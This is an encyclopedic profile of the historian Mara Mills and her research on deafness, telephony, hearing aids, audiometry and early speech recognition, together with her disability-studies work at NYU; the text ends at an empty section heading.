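# Mara Mills: historian of media, sound and disability at New York University

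## Education, career and the NYU Center for Disability Studies

Mara Mills is a historian of science and technology who studies how deafness, blindness and the measurement of human ability shaped telephones, hearing aids and computing. She is an associate professor in the Department of Media, Culture, and Communication at New York University (NYU) and directs the NYU Center for Disability Studies, which she founded in 2017 with the anthropologist Faye Ginsburg. In November 2019 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, published "Disability, Bias, and AI", a report by Mills and ten co-authors.

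Mills's work on the telephone is connected to her report on AI through the history of computing and through the Center. Early in the twentieth century, the telephone industry began to study speech, hearing and transmission together, as "communication engineering". Mills argues that phonetics and the education of deaf people were important to this new practice. According to *Mara Mills*, a profile from Penn Arts & Sciences at the University of Pennsylvania, communication engineering later gave rise to information theory (the mathematics of encoding and sending messages), digital coding and cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and living things). If that is right, deafness is part of the prehistory of computing. In March 2019, eight months before the report appeared, the Center joined AI Now and Microsoft in convening a meeting on disability and AI bias.

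### From biology to the telephone archives

Mills earned bachelor's degrees in biology and literature at the University of California, Santa Cruz, taught biology and English at Santa Cruz High School, and earned master's degrees in biology and science education. She told IEEE Life Members (2023), a group within the engineers' association IEEE, that she turned to history by accident. She had gone to a board meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science to speak about science education in Silicon Valley. Over lunch, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould told her about Harvard's History of Science department and encouraged her to apply.

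At Harvard, Mills became interested in electronics and was surprised at how little historians had written about a branch of engineering that had changed communication, computing and medicine. She went to the archives of AT&T, the company behind the Bell telephone system, where the corporate historian Sheldon Hochheiser helped her. The research became her doctoral dissertation, *The Dead Room: Deafness and Modern Communication Technologies* (2008). Her advisor was the historian of medicine Charles E. Rosenberg. She spent much of her time teaching biology at Harvard and Brown until a 2007 IEEE fellowship in electrical history paid for a final year of writing without teaching.

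She then held a postdoctoral position, and in spring 2010 she taught a course on "Writing Science" in Penn's English department. NYU then hired her as an assistant professor and later promoted her. For years her biographies listed *On the Phone*, a book from her dissertation research, as forthcoming from Duke University Press. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Mara Mills*, which records a visit in June 2019, still listed it that way. Her current faculty profile, NYU Steinhardt's *Mara Mills*, omits the title and credits her with more than 80 articles, chapters and reviews. Readers who want her whole argument about telephones therefore have to piece it together from journals and handbooks.

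Two of those articles won prizes. "Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization" won the 2013 Walter Benjamin Award for an outstanding article, according to the Media Ecology Association's *Past Awards*. It began as a paper for a workshop at the University of Texas at Austin, according to the workshop's co-leader Jeffrey Yost in the Charles Babbage Institute's *Mara Mills and W. Patrick McCray are New CBI Research Fellows* (2024). "Vocal Features", a history of speech recognition that Mills wrote with her former student Xiaochang Li, won the Society for the History of Technology's 2020 Bernard S. Finn IEEE History Prize for the year's best paper on the history of power, electronics, telecommunications or computing.

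Mills also shared the National Communication Association's Jim Ferris Award, which recognises general achievement in disability and communication, with Julie-Ann Scott-Pollock. NYU also credits her with the Irving Zola Award, which the Society for Disability Studies gives to an emerging scholar for a single paper. Her winning paper remains unidentified. The society's list of winners, *Previous SDS Awards*, goes back only to 2011 and does not include her, so she presumably won earlier.

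### Disability studies and its models

Disability studies grew out of activism and treats disability as a social, historical and political matter as well as a medical one. According to a chapter by Bowen, Kuo and Mills in Mills and Sanchez's *Crip Authorship* (2023), feminist and civil rights campaigns heavily influenced the disability movement, white men often led it in its early years, and universities largely excluded the activists. The field's first journal started in 1980 as a newsletter for medical sociologists and took its present name, *Disability Studies Quarterly*, in 1985.

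Newcomers to disability studies usually learn two models first. In the medical model, disability is an impairment or disorder located in the individual. In the social model, disabling environments and attitudes produce it. Suppose a wheelchair user arrives at a library and finds a flight of stairs at the door. Under the medical model, the problem is that the visitor's legs cannot manage the climb, and the remedy is surgery, rehabilitation or a better device. Under the social model, the problem is the stairs, which somebody chose to build. A ramp would end this particular disability without any change to the visitor's legs. The choice of model therefore determines whether the patient or the building's owner has to make changes.

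Critics of the social model, many of them disabled, object that it plays down the parts of disability that better buildings can't remove, such as chronic pain, fatigue or an illness that gets steadily worse. A ramp may get a visitor into the library, but the visitor may still be too exhausted to read. Defenders reply that the model separates impairment, meaning the condition of the body, from disability, meaning the disadvantage that society adds, and that it has always allowed for impairment. This reply is fair but incomplete, because it leaves pain to doctors, and pain may be most of what there is to discuss for someone with a chronic illness.

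Mills's own research makes it harder to separate impairment, as a biological fact, from disability, as a social one. With the historian Dan Bouk, she traced the concept of "impairment" to the American life insurance industry, which monitored people's health in the early twentieth century with the help of Hollerith punch-card machines, forerunners of the electronic computer. If insurers shaped the category while sorting their customers, then impairment is partly social too, and early data processing is part of its history.

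That way of thinking comes from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. Mills teaches a graduate introduction to the field at NYU, which covers how scholars have understood nature, technical systems, human perception and the social order as products of one another. She dates the turn towards disability among historians of technology to 2002, when *Artificial Parts, Practical Lives*, a collection on the history of prosthetics, came out. One of its editors, the Smithsonian curator Katherine Ott, argued in it that all useful technology assists somebody, so historians had no reason to set "assistive technology" apart or leave it out.

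Mills is also a founding editor of *Catalyst: Feminism, Theory, Technoscience*, a journal that combines feminist theory and STS. In 2019 she and three colleagues edited its special issue on "Crip Technoscience" ("crip" is an old insult that disabled activists and scholars have reclaimed). Her publication list, *Academic Writing*, also includes *Catalyst* roundtables on decolonial computing (2018) and on citation as a practice against discrimination (2021).

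### The Center for Disability Studies

Mills and Ginsburg wanted room, on campus and online, for disability scholarship, arts and activism, and "not just accommodations", as Mills put it to IEEE Life Members. Universities commonly have an office that arranges accommodations such as extra exam time and interpreters. The two ran the Center together until Ginsburg's term ended in 2024. Mills is now sole director, and Kevin Gotkin is assistant director.

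The NYU Center for Disability Studies' *Projects* describes a wide range of work. The Global Disability Dialogue, a monthly online gathering with sign language interpreters and captions, brings together activists, students and artists from several countries. A symposium at the Guggenheim Museum was about the building's spiral ramp. The Center and an NYU library built a web archive of 151 items from the Covid-19 pandemic, including petitions, social media posts and toolkits by disabled people. With Jaipreet Virdi and Wayne Tan, Mills also edits a Johns Hopkins University Press book series on disability in the history of science, technology and medicine.

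AI is a small part of this work. Besides the 2019 meeting, the Center runs an annual lecture series on disability and the history of computing with the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. In spring 2026, Jeff Nagy of York University spoke about attempts to diagnose depression by computer.

Outside grants pay for the larger projects. The Mellon Foundation is giving $1,045,000 over three years, ending in 2028, for Access for Small Arts Partnerships (ASAP), which helps small arts organisations make their spaces and online work accessible. The Ford Foundation supported *Proclaiming Disability Arts*, a book and community project directed by the writer Simi Linton, with Mills as co-principal investigator. Federal money has come from the National Science Foundation for research on the pandemic and from the National Endowment for the Humanities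 for work on cochlear implants.

Mills also founded and directs NYU's undergraduate minor in disability studies. For about 15 years she has taught "Disability, Technology, and Media", an undergraduate course that combines disability theory with practical training in making media accessible. Its topics include real and metaphorical prostheses, inclusive architecture, and staring. NYU describes the course as a model for many similar classes around the world, and gave Mills its Distinguished Teaching Award in 2022.

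Accessibility is a research subject for Mills as well as a classroom skill. In 2018–19, she and the writer Georgina Kleege produced a "crowd-sourced description" of the pas de deux in George Balanchine's ballet *Agon*, according to the NYU Center for Ballet and the Arts' *About Mara Mills*. They also worked with theatres to hire people to describe performances aloud for blind audience members. During a later fellowship, Mills wrote about the difference between description as part of the art and description as something owed to the audience as a matter of justice.

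### Two edited books

*Crip Authorship*, which Mills edited with Rebecca Sanchez, contains 35 essays on how disability shapes writing, media and art. Its subtitle, *Disability as Method*, reflects the book's treatment of disability as a way of working as well as a topic. The chapter by Bowen and colleagues examines the field itself, using a method borrowed from "#CommunicationSoWhite", an earlier study of race in communication research. The library review journal *Choice* named the book an Outstanding Academic Title for 2024, and a Korean translation appeared in 2026.

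*How to be Disabled in a Pandemic* (2025) came out of the three-year project funded by the National Science Foundation. Mills edited it with Ginsburg, Harris Kornstein and the anthropologist Rayna Rapp. The contributors follow disabled and chronically ill New Yorkers through Covid-19 in prisons, migrant detention centres, hospitals, housing shelters and the subway. They record protests against plans to ration medical care. They also show disabled people as experts, many of whom already knew how to work remotely, isolate and organise mutual aid when everyone else had to learn. The book bears on the dispute over the social model of disability, because the virus was a bodily threat that removing social barriers could not eliminate, but housing, work and city policy greatly affected who faced it.

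In September 2026 the book won the Foundation for the Sociology of Health and Illness Book Prize. The award is worth £1,000 and goes to the most significant recent contribution to medical sociology, according to the British Sociological Association's *FSHI Book Prize 2026 Winner Announcement* (2026).

### Posts and projects in late 2026

Mills is a research fellow of the Charles Babbage Institute, a centre for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, and sits on the Association for Computing Machinery's history committee. She is due to be a visiting professor at the University of Tokyo's Tokyo College in 2027 and in Yale's film and media programme in 2027–28. Her current research includes the histories of information theory and of optical character recognition, which lets machines read print.

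She is also writing a book on time stretching with Jonathan Sterne, a leading scholar of sound. Playing a recording at double speed normally raises its pitch by an octave. Time stretching changes the speed without changing the pitch, for instance by cutting the sound into very short pieces and dropping or repeating some of them. Mills and Sterne had already published articles on "aural speed reading" and on an early device for regulating time and pitch. Sterne died in March 2025, and the NYU Center for Disability Studies (2025) posted a short message of mourning. NYU still lists the book as work in progress, with a podcast series by the producer Benjamen Walker as a preview.

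With the anthropologist Michele Friedner, Mills is editing "The Global Cochlear Implant", a collection of historical and ethnographic essays. A cochlear implant is a surgically placed device that turns sound into electrical signals and sends them directly to the auditory nerve. The project held a two-day meeting at the University of Chicago in October 2024. A year earlier, Mills and Friedner both contributed to a white paper on what researchers do and do not know about the lives of deaf people with and without implants. The contributors, who included audiologists, psychologists and historians, focused on experiences of communication and asked how diagnosis and therapy shape them.

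## Deafness, the telephone and the idea of assistive pretext

Mills's book *On the Phone* was meant to explain at length how telephone engineers' study of deafness and speech contributed to the theory behind digital media. Its subtitle in the Penn profile was *Deafness and Communication Engineering*, but by her 2019 visit to the Max Planck Institute, "Hearing Loss" had replaced "Deafness". The book was apparently still unpublished in November 2026, so she makes the argument mainly in three articles from 2010 and 2011.

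### From the telephone to information theory

Gardiner Greene Hubbard and Thomas Sanders, who financed the Bell Telephone Company in 1877, both had deaf children whom Alexander Graham Bell tutored. Bell was an oralist who wanted deaf children to speak and lip-read instead of signing. Oralist teachers had long treated speech as a set of movements and vibrations that a pupil could see or feel.

Mills (2011), in *On Disability and Cybernetics*, argues that telephone engineers came to treat speech in much the same way, for commercial reasons. A telephone turns vibrations in the air into a varying electric current. The company charges for carrying that current, and its cables have limited capacity. If listeners can do without some part of the speech wave, the company can leave it out and carry more calls. To identify those parts, engineers had to study how the mouth produces speech and how the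 ear receives it.

In the 1920s Homer Dudley of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, designed the vocoder ("voice coder"), hoping to fit as many calls as possible through a transatlantic cable. Filters split the speech wave into narrow frequency bands, roughly as the inner ear does. The machine measured each band's changing strength, discarded everything else, and used the measurements to rebuild the speech. Dudley reasoned that the information in speech came from the movements of the lips, tongue and other vocal organs, and that eight or ten bands could describe those movements. According to Mills, lip-reading inspired the design.

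Claude Shannon worked out information theory at Bell Labs and published it in 1948. It measures how much information a message contains, and so how compactly a sender can encode it. Text can be shortened by using the statistics of the language. Morse code, for example, gives the common letter E a single dot and uses longer sequences for Q, X and Z. Speech is a continuous wave, which no system can copy perfectly, so Shannon proposed a "fidelity criterion", a function ρ(x, y) that scores the damage when message x arrives as y. For telephone speech, he suggested, the score could be the proportion of words that listeners get wrong. Leaving out sounds the ear cannot detect would then not count as damage, and the MP3 format later applied the same principle to music.

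Mills says that the vocoder inspired Shannon "in part". His theory also drew on telegraphy, which, as Mills acknowledges, set many of the standards for coding and error correction. Ralph Hartley's 1928 paper on measuring information covered telegraph, telephone and television signals alike. But unlike telegraphy, the telephone network had to turn continuous speech into signals automatically and on a huge scale. Mills credits that problem with creating the demand for Shannon's theory and for pulse code modulation, the first digital sampling technology, which measures a wave at regular intervals and sends the measurements as numbers. Research on speech and hearing therefore gave engineers a working example of compression and a strong reason to want a general theory, though it is harder to show that it gave them the theory itself.

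### The sound spectrograph

Bell engineers built the sound spectrograph in the 1940s as a by-product of the vocoder. It drew spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency in a sound is over time. In *Deaf Jam*, Mills (2010) writes that the machine was meant from the beginning both to make telephone transmission more efficient and to help deaf people communicate orally.

Deaf readers connected the two purposes because if someone who has never heard a word can identify it from its spectrogram, the picture must contain the features that make the word recognisable. An engineer can then try discarding whatever the picture leaves out. Mills calls deaf subjects' ability to read spectrograms the best evidence that the engineers had found those features. Spectrograms also suggested that much of the content of speech was redundant, and Mills argues that the machine directly influenced information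 theory. Researchers later used the machine in work on speech recognition.

On 5 April 1945, Ralph Potter of Bell Labs applied for the patent that became *Translation of Visual Symbols* (1947), which he assigned to Bell Labs, and filed a companion application on ways of making spectrograms. Both concerned visible records of speech. That November, the laboratory showed the press a deaf student who looked at speech on a screen and repeated the words correctly. *Deaf Enabled to "See" Words* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper report archived in Papers Past, said that the student had previously "made strange noises in an effort to speak". The demonstrators said that the device was not ready for sale, and the report raised the possibility of a telephone that would let deaf people see what the other person was saying.

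Mills calls this pattern "assistive pretext". It means using disabled people to justify or test a technology that its makers then redirect to larger markets, often neglecting disabled people. The phrase seems to date from *Deaf Jam*, although her 2008 dissertation discusses some of the same material. Scholars working between sound studies and deaf studies have since used it to describe how engineers treated deaf people as both the intended beneficiaries and the test subjects of their inventions.

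Bell Labs invoked deaf people in its publicity for the spectrograph and relied on deaf readers for evidence. AT&T paid for the work through the laboratory and owned the patent. The work gave the telephone business knowledge about efficient transmission and speech researchers a new instrument. Deaf people who wanted to use a telephone were still waiting two decades later. In September 1966 Robert Weitbrecht, a deaf physicist in California, wrote that the telephone companies "have not offered anything at realistic rates to deaf people". His letter opens *A Chance Encounter*, a chapter about his life. Weitbrecht and others had begun developing their own device, using cast-off teleprinters.

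The term "pretext" describes who bore the risk better than it describes the engineers' motives. Bell Labs kept its patent and findings whether or not the visual telephone ever arrived, while the deaf people who had helped with the research needed the telephone itself. The term also suggests bad faith, which Mills's account does not require, since she says that the engineers designed the machine partly for deaf people. Laboratories often drop unpromising applications, and a screen of moving patterns may simply have been too expensive, or too hard to read at the speed of conversation.

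### The hearing glove

Cybernetics centres on feedback, in which a system uses the results of its past performance to correct itself. Its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invited the deaf-blind writer Helen Keller, who had toured Bell Labs in 1949, to try a glove that turned sound into vibrations. He told her the glove was his first "constructive application of cybernetics to human beings".

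Mills traced the glove through Keller's papers at the American Foundation for the Blind, Wiener's at MIT, and the archives of AT&T and Northwestern University. She also interviewed Leon Levine, who had worked on it as a graduate student. She found that Wiener neither invented the glove nor contributed to it technically, and that the idea had come from the telephone company.

In 1922 the psychologist Robert Gault of Northwestern began speaking into one end of a metal tube while his subjects held their hands over the other and described the bursts of air. In 1925 he asked Harvey Fletcher, AT&T's director of speech and hearing research, for telephone receivers with exposed diaphragms that people could touch. Deaf volunteers and schoolchildren, some of whom Mills thinks had little choice, practised with these "teletactors" for hundreds of hours over two years. Bell Labs later supplied a version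 that split speech into five frequency bands, one for each finger. Skin is a poor substitute for the ear. A physicist who reviewed the project in 1928 found that a vibration had to change in frequency by about 30% before people noticed. Gault told Time, in *Teletactor*, that his instrument would probably never replace lip-reading.

Jerome Wiesner of MIT returned from a visit to Bell Labs in early 1948 with a proposal for a "tactile vocoder". He had seen the spectrograph there and disliked that it was not portable and occupied the user's eyes. Levine's version filtered speech from a microphone into five bands and extracted the envelope of each, meaning the slow rise and fall in its strength. The envelopes controlled five vibrators, at frequencies low enough for fingertips to feel. Dudley had proposed much the same thing in a 1937 patent application.

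Wiesner and Levine soon judged the glove "inadequate" for conveying speech, and Levine decided that its most pressing use was to help deaf people correct their own voices by comparing their vibrations with those of a hearing speaker. Leo Sablosky, a deaf-blind man who lived nearby, practised with it for a day in 1949. Wiesner, Wiener and Levine reported in *Science* that his speech began to improve immediately, but one man's practice over one day is weak evidence. On 2 March 1950 Keller tried the glove for about an hour. She could recognise the tone and tempo of some vibrations but could not make out words. The project ended in 1951 after Wiener fell out with Wiesner and other colleagues.

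Mills uses the glove to challenge a well-known account of cybernetics. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that Wiener's generation came to think of information as a pattern independent of any body or material. The historian Ronald Kline also read the glove as a device that disembodied information. Mills replies that its builders thought constantly about material matters such as the sensitivity of skin and the vibration of a voice, and that they had firm ideas about which bodies and voices were acceptable. Wiener called the intonation of deaf speakers "grotesque and harsh" and wanted the glove to correct it. The builders gave little weight to sign language or finger spelling, although Mills points out that these might have been faster. She concludes that the builders cared more about fitting deaf people into the hearing world than about efficiency.

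Her evidence for that reading is strong. The glove is weaker evidence that deafness shaped the founding ideas of cybernetics, because Wiener became interested in the glove only as he was finishing *Cybernetics* in 1948. The case for influence has to rest on the earlier telephone research. Wiener supports this case by calling telephony "the best studied and most familiar technique of communication".

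Some deaf people had their own uses for such devices. After newspapers covered the glove in 1950, David Mudgett, a deaf former teacher in Florida, wrote to Wiener that he often held a hearing aid in his hand to catch the accents in speech, to follow music, or "just to enjoy the medley of sounds around me". P. G. McGowan, a laboratory manager for a baby-food company, had been one of Gault's subjects and remembered a sealed, very hot room and an aluminium button through which he could recognise tunes.

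### Hearing aids and small electronics

Hearing aid users had a different relationship with the electronics industry because they were its customers. In *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization*, Mills (2011) argues against histories that date the shrinking of electronics to the transistor or to military demand in the Second World War. Her sources include company records, a museum collection of hearing aids at Kent State University, advertisements, and the memoirs of women who wore the devices.

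In 1923 AT&T's manufacturing branch, Western Electric, brought out a hearing aid that weighed 220 pounds and cost $5,000. By the end of 1924 it had a seven-pound model. Customers wanted aids that nobody would notice, and many put up with worse sound to get them. Vacuum-tube aids could amplify sound by up to 70 decibels, compared with about 15 for most of the older carbon aids, but in 1939 AT&T engineers still expected carbon aids to outsell them simply because they were smaller. The writer Frances Warfield, who did not want to look like "a walking telephone", chose the smallest aid in the shop even though it was noisy and weak.

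That demand funded new components. In 1937 Raytheon asked its engineer Norman Krim to find new markets for small vacuum tubes, and after a week of evenings in MIT's library he chose hearing aids. Soon 95% of hearing aid manufacturers were buying his "subminiature" tubes. During the Second World War, similar tubes powered the proximity fuze, which set off a shell when it came near its target. After the war, hearing aid makers adopted the fuze's printed circuits, which replaced loose wiring with conducting lines on a board. One manufacturer advertised the change as "Science turns deadly weapon into aid to deaf", but Mills points out that hearing aids had already supplied part of the weapon's technology.

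Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, and AT&T let makers of hearing aids use it without paying royalties. Customers returned Raytheon's first transistors because a slight knock could break them. Once the company could make a sturdier kind, Krim toured the largest hearing-aid firms and took $3 million in orders in two weeks. Americans bought 200,000 transistor hearing aids in 1953. Many failed within weeks because of moisture from the wearer's body, which led the engineer Jack Kilby to look for better ways to seal transistors into circuits. Kilby later designed an integrated circuit, or chip, at Texas Instruments in 1958. The first commercial use of chips was also in hearing aids.

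The *New York Times* called these customers "human guinea pigs". Mills objects that many hard of hearing people were inventing, making and selling the devices. Zenith, whose president had lost most of his hearing in a car accident, employed hundreds of hard of hearing workers. According to one journalist, everyone hired for the line that mass-produced Raytheon's sturdier transistors was deaf and wore an experimental aid.

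Mills limits her claim about how much hearing aids influenced later developments. She credits the military's demand for reliability with encouraging an important later transistor design, and she says hearing aids lost their lead in the 1970s, when the microprocessor put a computer on a chip. Other historians have accepted this qualified account. In *Amplifying History*, an article for the Computer History Museum, Brock (2024) credits Mills with showing that hard of hearing people were consistently among the earliest buyers of new electronics.

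### The curb-cut reply

Defenders of mass-market technology answer the charge of assistive pretext by comparing such technology to curb cuts, the small ramps where pavements meet roads. Wheelchair users need curb cuts, but parents with pushchairs and travellers with suitcases like them too, and this popularity doesn't make them less useful to the people who needed them first. Defenders argue that a device that sells in the millions should likewise become cheaper and better for everybody, including its disabled users.

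The reply is weak in the case of the spectrograph. Wheelchair users can still use a curb cut when other people start to use it, but a more efficient telephone network doesn't help someone who cannot hear the call. The reply fits Weitbrecht's teleprinters better, because deaf people did benefit from machines built for other customers, although they got the machines second-hand and had to do the engineering themselves.

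The history of hearing aids supports the reply better. Chips developed for computing eventually returned to hearing aids and made possible noise reduction, feedback cancellation and wireless links to other equipment. Microprocessors were available in the early 1970s, but digital hearing aids did not become common for another decade, partly because the early ones were many times larger than the models they were supposed to replace.

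Cheaper parts did not always make hearing aids cheaper either. In 1943 Zenith's president, Eugene McDonald, paid nearly $200 for a hearing aid and later learned that the same parts cost a tenth as much in radios or telephones, so he ordered his company to start making its own hearing aids. Mills attributes persistent overpricing to weak regulation, corruption and customers who were well-off or desperate enough to pay. Insurance rarely covered the devices, and when she wrote in 2011 only about one in five Americans with hearing loss wore one, partly because of the cost.

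## Hearing tests, speech recognition and reading machines

The result of a hearing test depends on what the tester counts as normal. Mills has studied where such norms came from and how engineers used them in machines that test hearing, recognise speech and read print.

*Testing Hearing* (Oxford University Press, 2020), a collection of historical essays edited by Tkaczyk, Mills and Hui, covers how doctors test people's hearing and how engineers test other things, such as loudspeakers, by listening to them. The editors argue that the two practices have shaped each other since the early nineteenth century. Demand for hearing tests rose around 1900 because new laws compensated injured workers and because schools, conservatories and armies wanted to measure aptitude.

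The book's twelve case studies span 200 years. They include surveys of schoolchildren and the training of sonar operators, according to Sound & Science's *Testing Hearing*, an online companion where the contributors have posted historical sources. Sebastian Klotz's chapter is about the 1898–99 Cambridge expedition to the Torres Strait, whose members gave islanders a long series of hearing tests. In his review of the book for the journal *Technology and Culture*, the historian Graeme Gooday (2021) remarks that the tests revealed more about the visitors' assumptions than about the islanders' hearing.

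Gooday praised the book for treating hearing tests as a political matter and named Mills's chapter among those most likely to interest historians of technology. But he found the editors' claim that "Hearing no longer exists without audiometry" somewhat elliptical. The claim is literally false, since most people hear all day without being tested. It is easier to defend as a claim about institutions, because a doctor or an insurer can hardly discuss somebody's hearing now without a measurement. Gooday also thought many readers would have welcomed an explanation of how "normal hearing" emerged in the 1920s as a convenient statistical construct in AT&T's drive for efficiency. That is a serious gap in a book centred on normal hearing, although Mills had written about some of this history nine years earlier.

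### How an audiogram works

Audiometry measures a person's hearing against a standard of normal hearing. In the basic test, the listener wears earphones in a quiet booth. The tester plays a pure tone, a sound of a single frequency, into one ear and varies its strength to find the listener's threshold, the faintest level they can detect. The tester repeats this at other frequencies and in the other ear, then plots the thresholds on a chart called an audiogram. Background noise can drown out the faintest tones, so lecture notes from UC San Diego warn students not to trust the low end of a test in a noisy booth.

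The audiogram gives each threshold in decibels of hearing level (HL):

HL = 20 log₁₀(P / P₀)

Here P is the sound pressure of the faintest tone that the listener can hear, and P₀ is the pressure that the average normal ear needs at the same frequency. If the two are equal, the hearing level is zero. Every further 20 decibels means that the listener needs ten times as much pressure. An invented listener might have these results in one ear:

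| Frequency (hertz) | Threshold (decibels HL) | Pressure needed, compared with the average normal ear |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | the same |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 times |
| 2,000 | 40 | 100 times |
| 4,000 | 60 | 1,000 times |

This listener hears low notes as well as the average person but misses faint high ones. Consonants such as "s" and "f" depend heavily on high frequencies, so the listener may hear someone talking but mistake the words.

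Zero on the audiogram marks average hearing, not silence, so people with better than average hearing have negative thresholds. The sound pressure at zero varies with frequency because the ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. The audiogram shows this uneven curve of average hearing as a straight line.

In a history of the chart, Jerger (2013) traces that line to three men who worked together in New York after the First World War. R. L. Wegel and Harvey Fletcher, physicists in the Bell telephone system, designed the Western Electric 1-A, the first audiometer sold in the United States. Edmund Fowler, an ear doctor, tried it on patients.

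Fowler wanted to answer patients who asked how much hearing they had left. He divided the range of hearing into steps, each a tenfold increase in pressure, from the faintest audible sound to the point where a listener begins to feel the sound. A normal ear had about 6.7 steps at middle frequencies. The listener in the table has lost two of them at 2,000 hertz, or 30%, so Fowler would have reported 70% of normal hearing.

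Fletcher thought the percentage was useful for talking to patients but not accurate enough, and some ear doctors disliked that it depended on the threshold of feeling. He persuaded Fowler to give up percentages, and over the following years decibels replaced the steps. But Fletcher kept Fowler's line for normal hearing at the top of the chart and renumbered it from 100% to zero, which is why the numbers on an audiogram get larger towards the bottom.

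A norm of this kind depends on whose hearing is averaged. If the reference group had needed 10 decibels more at every frequency, each threshold in the table would be 10 decibels lower, even though the listener's hearing was the same. Charts used to show "hearing loss", until Hallowell Davis of the Central Institute for the Deaf in St Louis pointed out that a loss can only be measured against the same patient's earlier hearing. Audiologists now say "hearing level", which also suits people born deaf, who have not lost any hearing.

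### The telephone company's part

AT&T was interested in hearing because its customers had to understand speech that its lines had weakened and distorted. Its engineers measured transmission efficiency in "miles of standard cable" until 1923, when the Bell system adopted the unit that soon became the decibel. Fletcher then used the decibel in the audiogram, so the same unit could describe both loss on a telephone line and hearing loss.

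In "Deafening" (2011), which she lists among her writing on the history of the audiogram, Mills argues that telephone engineers redefined noise as interference, applied the idea to every kind of signal, and compared the effects of noise with those of hearing loss. On this view, even a person with excellent hearing is partly deaf on a crackling line or beside a busy road, and deafening became an ordinary part of industrial life. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science has applied Mills's concept of "transmission impairment" to city noise, which investigators first measured with methods from hearing tests and telephone engineering.

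The shared unit and staff are good evidence that the telephone company shaped how doctors measure hearing, but weaker evidence that it invented normal hearing. The German ear doctor A. Hartmann was already using tuning forks to chart patients' hearing as a percentage of normal in 1885, and Cordia Bunch had built an audiometer at the University of Iowa by 1919. Fowler, a doctor thinking of his patients, also put the normal line where it is. AT&T's contribution was to make the comparison precise and to sell a machine that other doctors could use.

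Pure tones are easy to control, but they are unlike conversation. In 1952 the audiologist Ira Hirsh asked "what are the observable events in hearing?", a problem Mills takes up in her chapter of *Testing Hearing*. The chapter follows the use of speech as a test material from phonograph recordings in the late nineteenth century to diagnostic tests after the Second World War. American physicians had tried to turn Bell's telephone into a hearing test, without much success. According to Gooday, Mills shows that clinicians then turned towards the spoken word because of difficulties with early audiometers.

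According to Sound & Science's *Testing Hearing with Speech*, Mills's main argument is that the measurement of "hearing loss for speech" came from telephone engineers' articulation tests. One person reads syllables into a telephone and another writes down what they hear at the other end. Nonsense syllables work well because the listener can't guess them from context. The number the listener gets right, say 80 out of 100, measures how well the line transmits speech. An audiologist can use the same procedure with good equipment to measure how well a patient hears speech.

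Mills also connects the tests with factory quality control, in which inspectors check products against a standard and pull out the doubtful ones. Schools screened children in a similar way. A phonograph played recorded speech to a whole class through earphones, and children with poor results could go on to a fuller examination. Acoustics Today (2021) quotes Fletcher's 1929 estimate that about a million children had been tested. Bell engineers also tested the wider public, and *The Bell System Technical Journal* published their "Results of the World's Fair Hearing Tests" in 1940.

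The factory comparison fits screening better than diagnosis. Quality control protects the buyer of the product, but a hearing test may be meant to help the person who takes it. A child who keeps missing what the teacher says has good reason to want somebody to notice. The comparison is more troubling when an employer or an army does the testing, because somebody can then lose a job over a poor score.

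### From voiceprints to speech recognition

Speech tests needed a standard set of sounds for scoring listeners, and machines that recognise speech needed something similar for speakers. In *Vocal Features*, Li and Mills (2019) trace the search for the latter from 1908 to 1970, starting with collections that had nearly the opposite purpose.

Early phonographic archives held "vocal portraits", recordings of particular people's voices. These collections led researchers in several countries to ask which features make a person's voice recognisable. Researchers also made pictures of voices with instruments such as the phonautograph, which traced vibrations on paper, and later with Bell Labs' sound spectrograph, which showed much more detail.

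In "voiceprint" identification, an examiner compares a spectrogram of an unknown voice, such as one from a threatening telephone call, with a spectrogram of a suspect saying the same words. If the patterns are similar enough, the examiner concludes that the speaker is the same. The method began to succeed in court and as a business in the 1960s. This success led scientists to examine it more closely, and they eventually discredited both its accuracy and its rationale.

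The rationale for voiceprints rested on a bad analogy with fingerprints. The ridges of the skin hardly change, but a spectrogram records speech, which varies when the speaker is tired, hurried or ill. A telephone line alters the pattern further. An examiner therefore needs to know whether two recordings differ more than one person's recordings normally do. Thomas (1981), in *Voiceprint*, reviewed the available studies and concluded that they did not establish the method's accuracy in realistic criminal investigations.

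Forensic voice comparison continued after the failure of the voiceprint, which relied on examiners matching shapes by eye. For example, Chan and Wang, researchers at two Hong Kong universities, examine whether two sets of numerical measurements identify speakers better together than separately.

Meanwhile, engineers had begun using collections of spectrograms for speech recognition. Examiners in voice identification compare spectrograms of the same words to find differences between speakers, but those differences make speech recognition harder. A child has a shorter vocal tract than an adult, so the resonances in a child's "bee" are higher and the two spectrograms do not line up. A person looking at them may be able to allow for that, but a machine of the period could do so only if its designers had specified which parts of the pattern mattered and how much they could vary.

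Designers therefore wanted what Li and Mills call "fundamental invariants", features of a speech sound that stay the same whoever makes it. To find them, they needed recordings of many people saying the same things, which a machine could process in the same way. The spectrogram changed from a record of one speaker into a model of what speakers have in common.

Li and Mills describe an accompanying shift from the sound archive to the acoustic database. An archive keeps a recording because of who is speaking, and so that someone can listen to it one day, whereas a database uses it mainly for comparison with other recordings, and the speaker's name may hardly matter. In *Listening to the Archive*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains the article, Birdsall and Tkaczyk (2019) likewise describe the database as a place for comparing recordings on a large scale.

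The authors attribute the spectrogram's new role to the demands of automated processing. That explains the databases well, but the idea of common features predates the machines that relied on it. Deaf readers at Bell Labs were already trying to identify words from spectrograms in the 1940s, which also required ignoring whatever was peculiar to the speaker. Automation seems to have made this existing use of the spectrogram dominant and removed the human reader, who could make allowances.

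*Vocal Features* stops in 1970, well before today's speech recognition. Triple Canopy's *How to Own a Pool and Like It* describes how DARPA, the American defence research agency, later set out to replace a jumble of private speech collections with one standard resource. It treats that standardisation as a foundation of current voice-controlled search and forensic speaker recognition. Many deep-learning systems for audio take spectrograms as input. One could reasonably infer from this history that a system will do badly with voices unlike those in its database, including those of many deaf speakers, but Li and Mills argue only about the earlier machines. Mills addresses outliers in AI directly in the 2019 report.

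### Optophones and machines that read print

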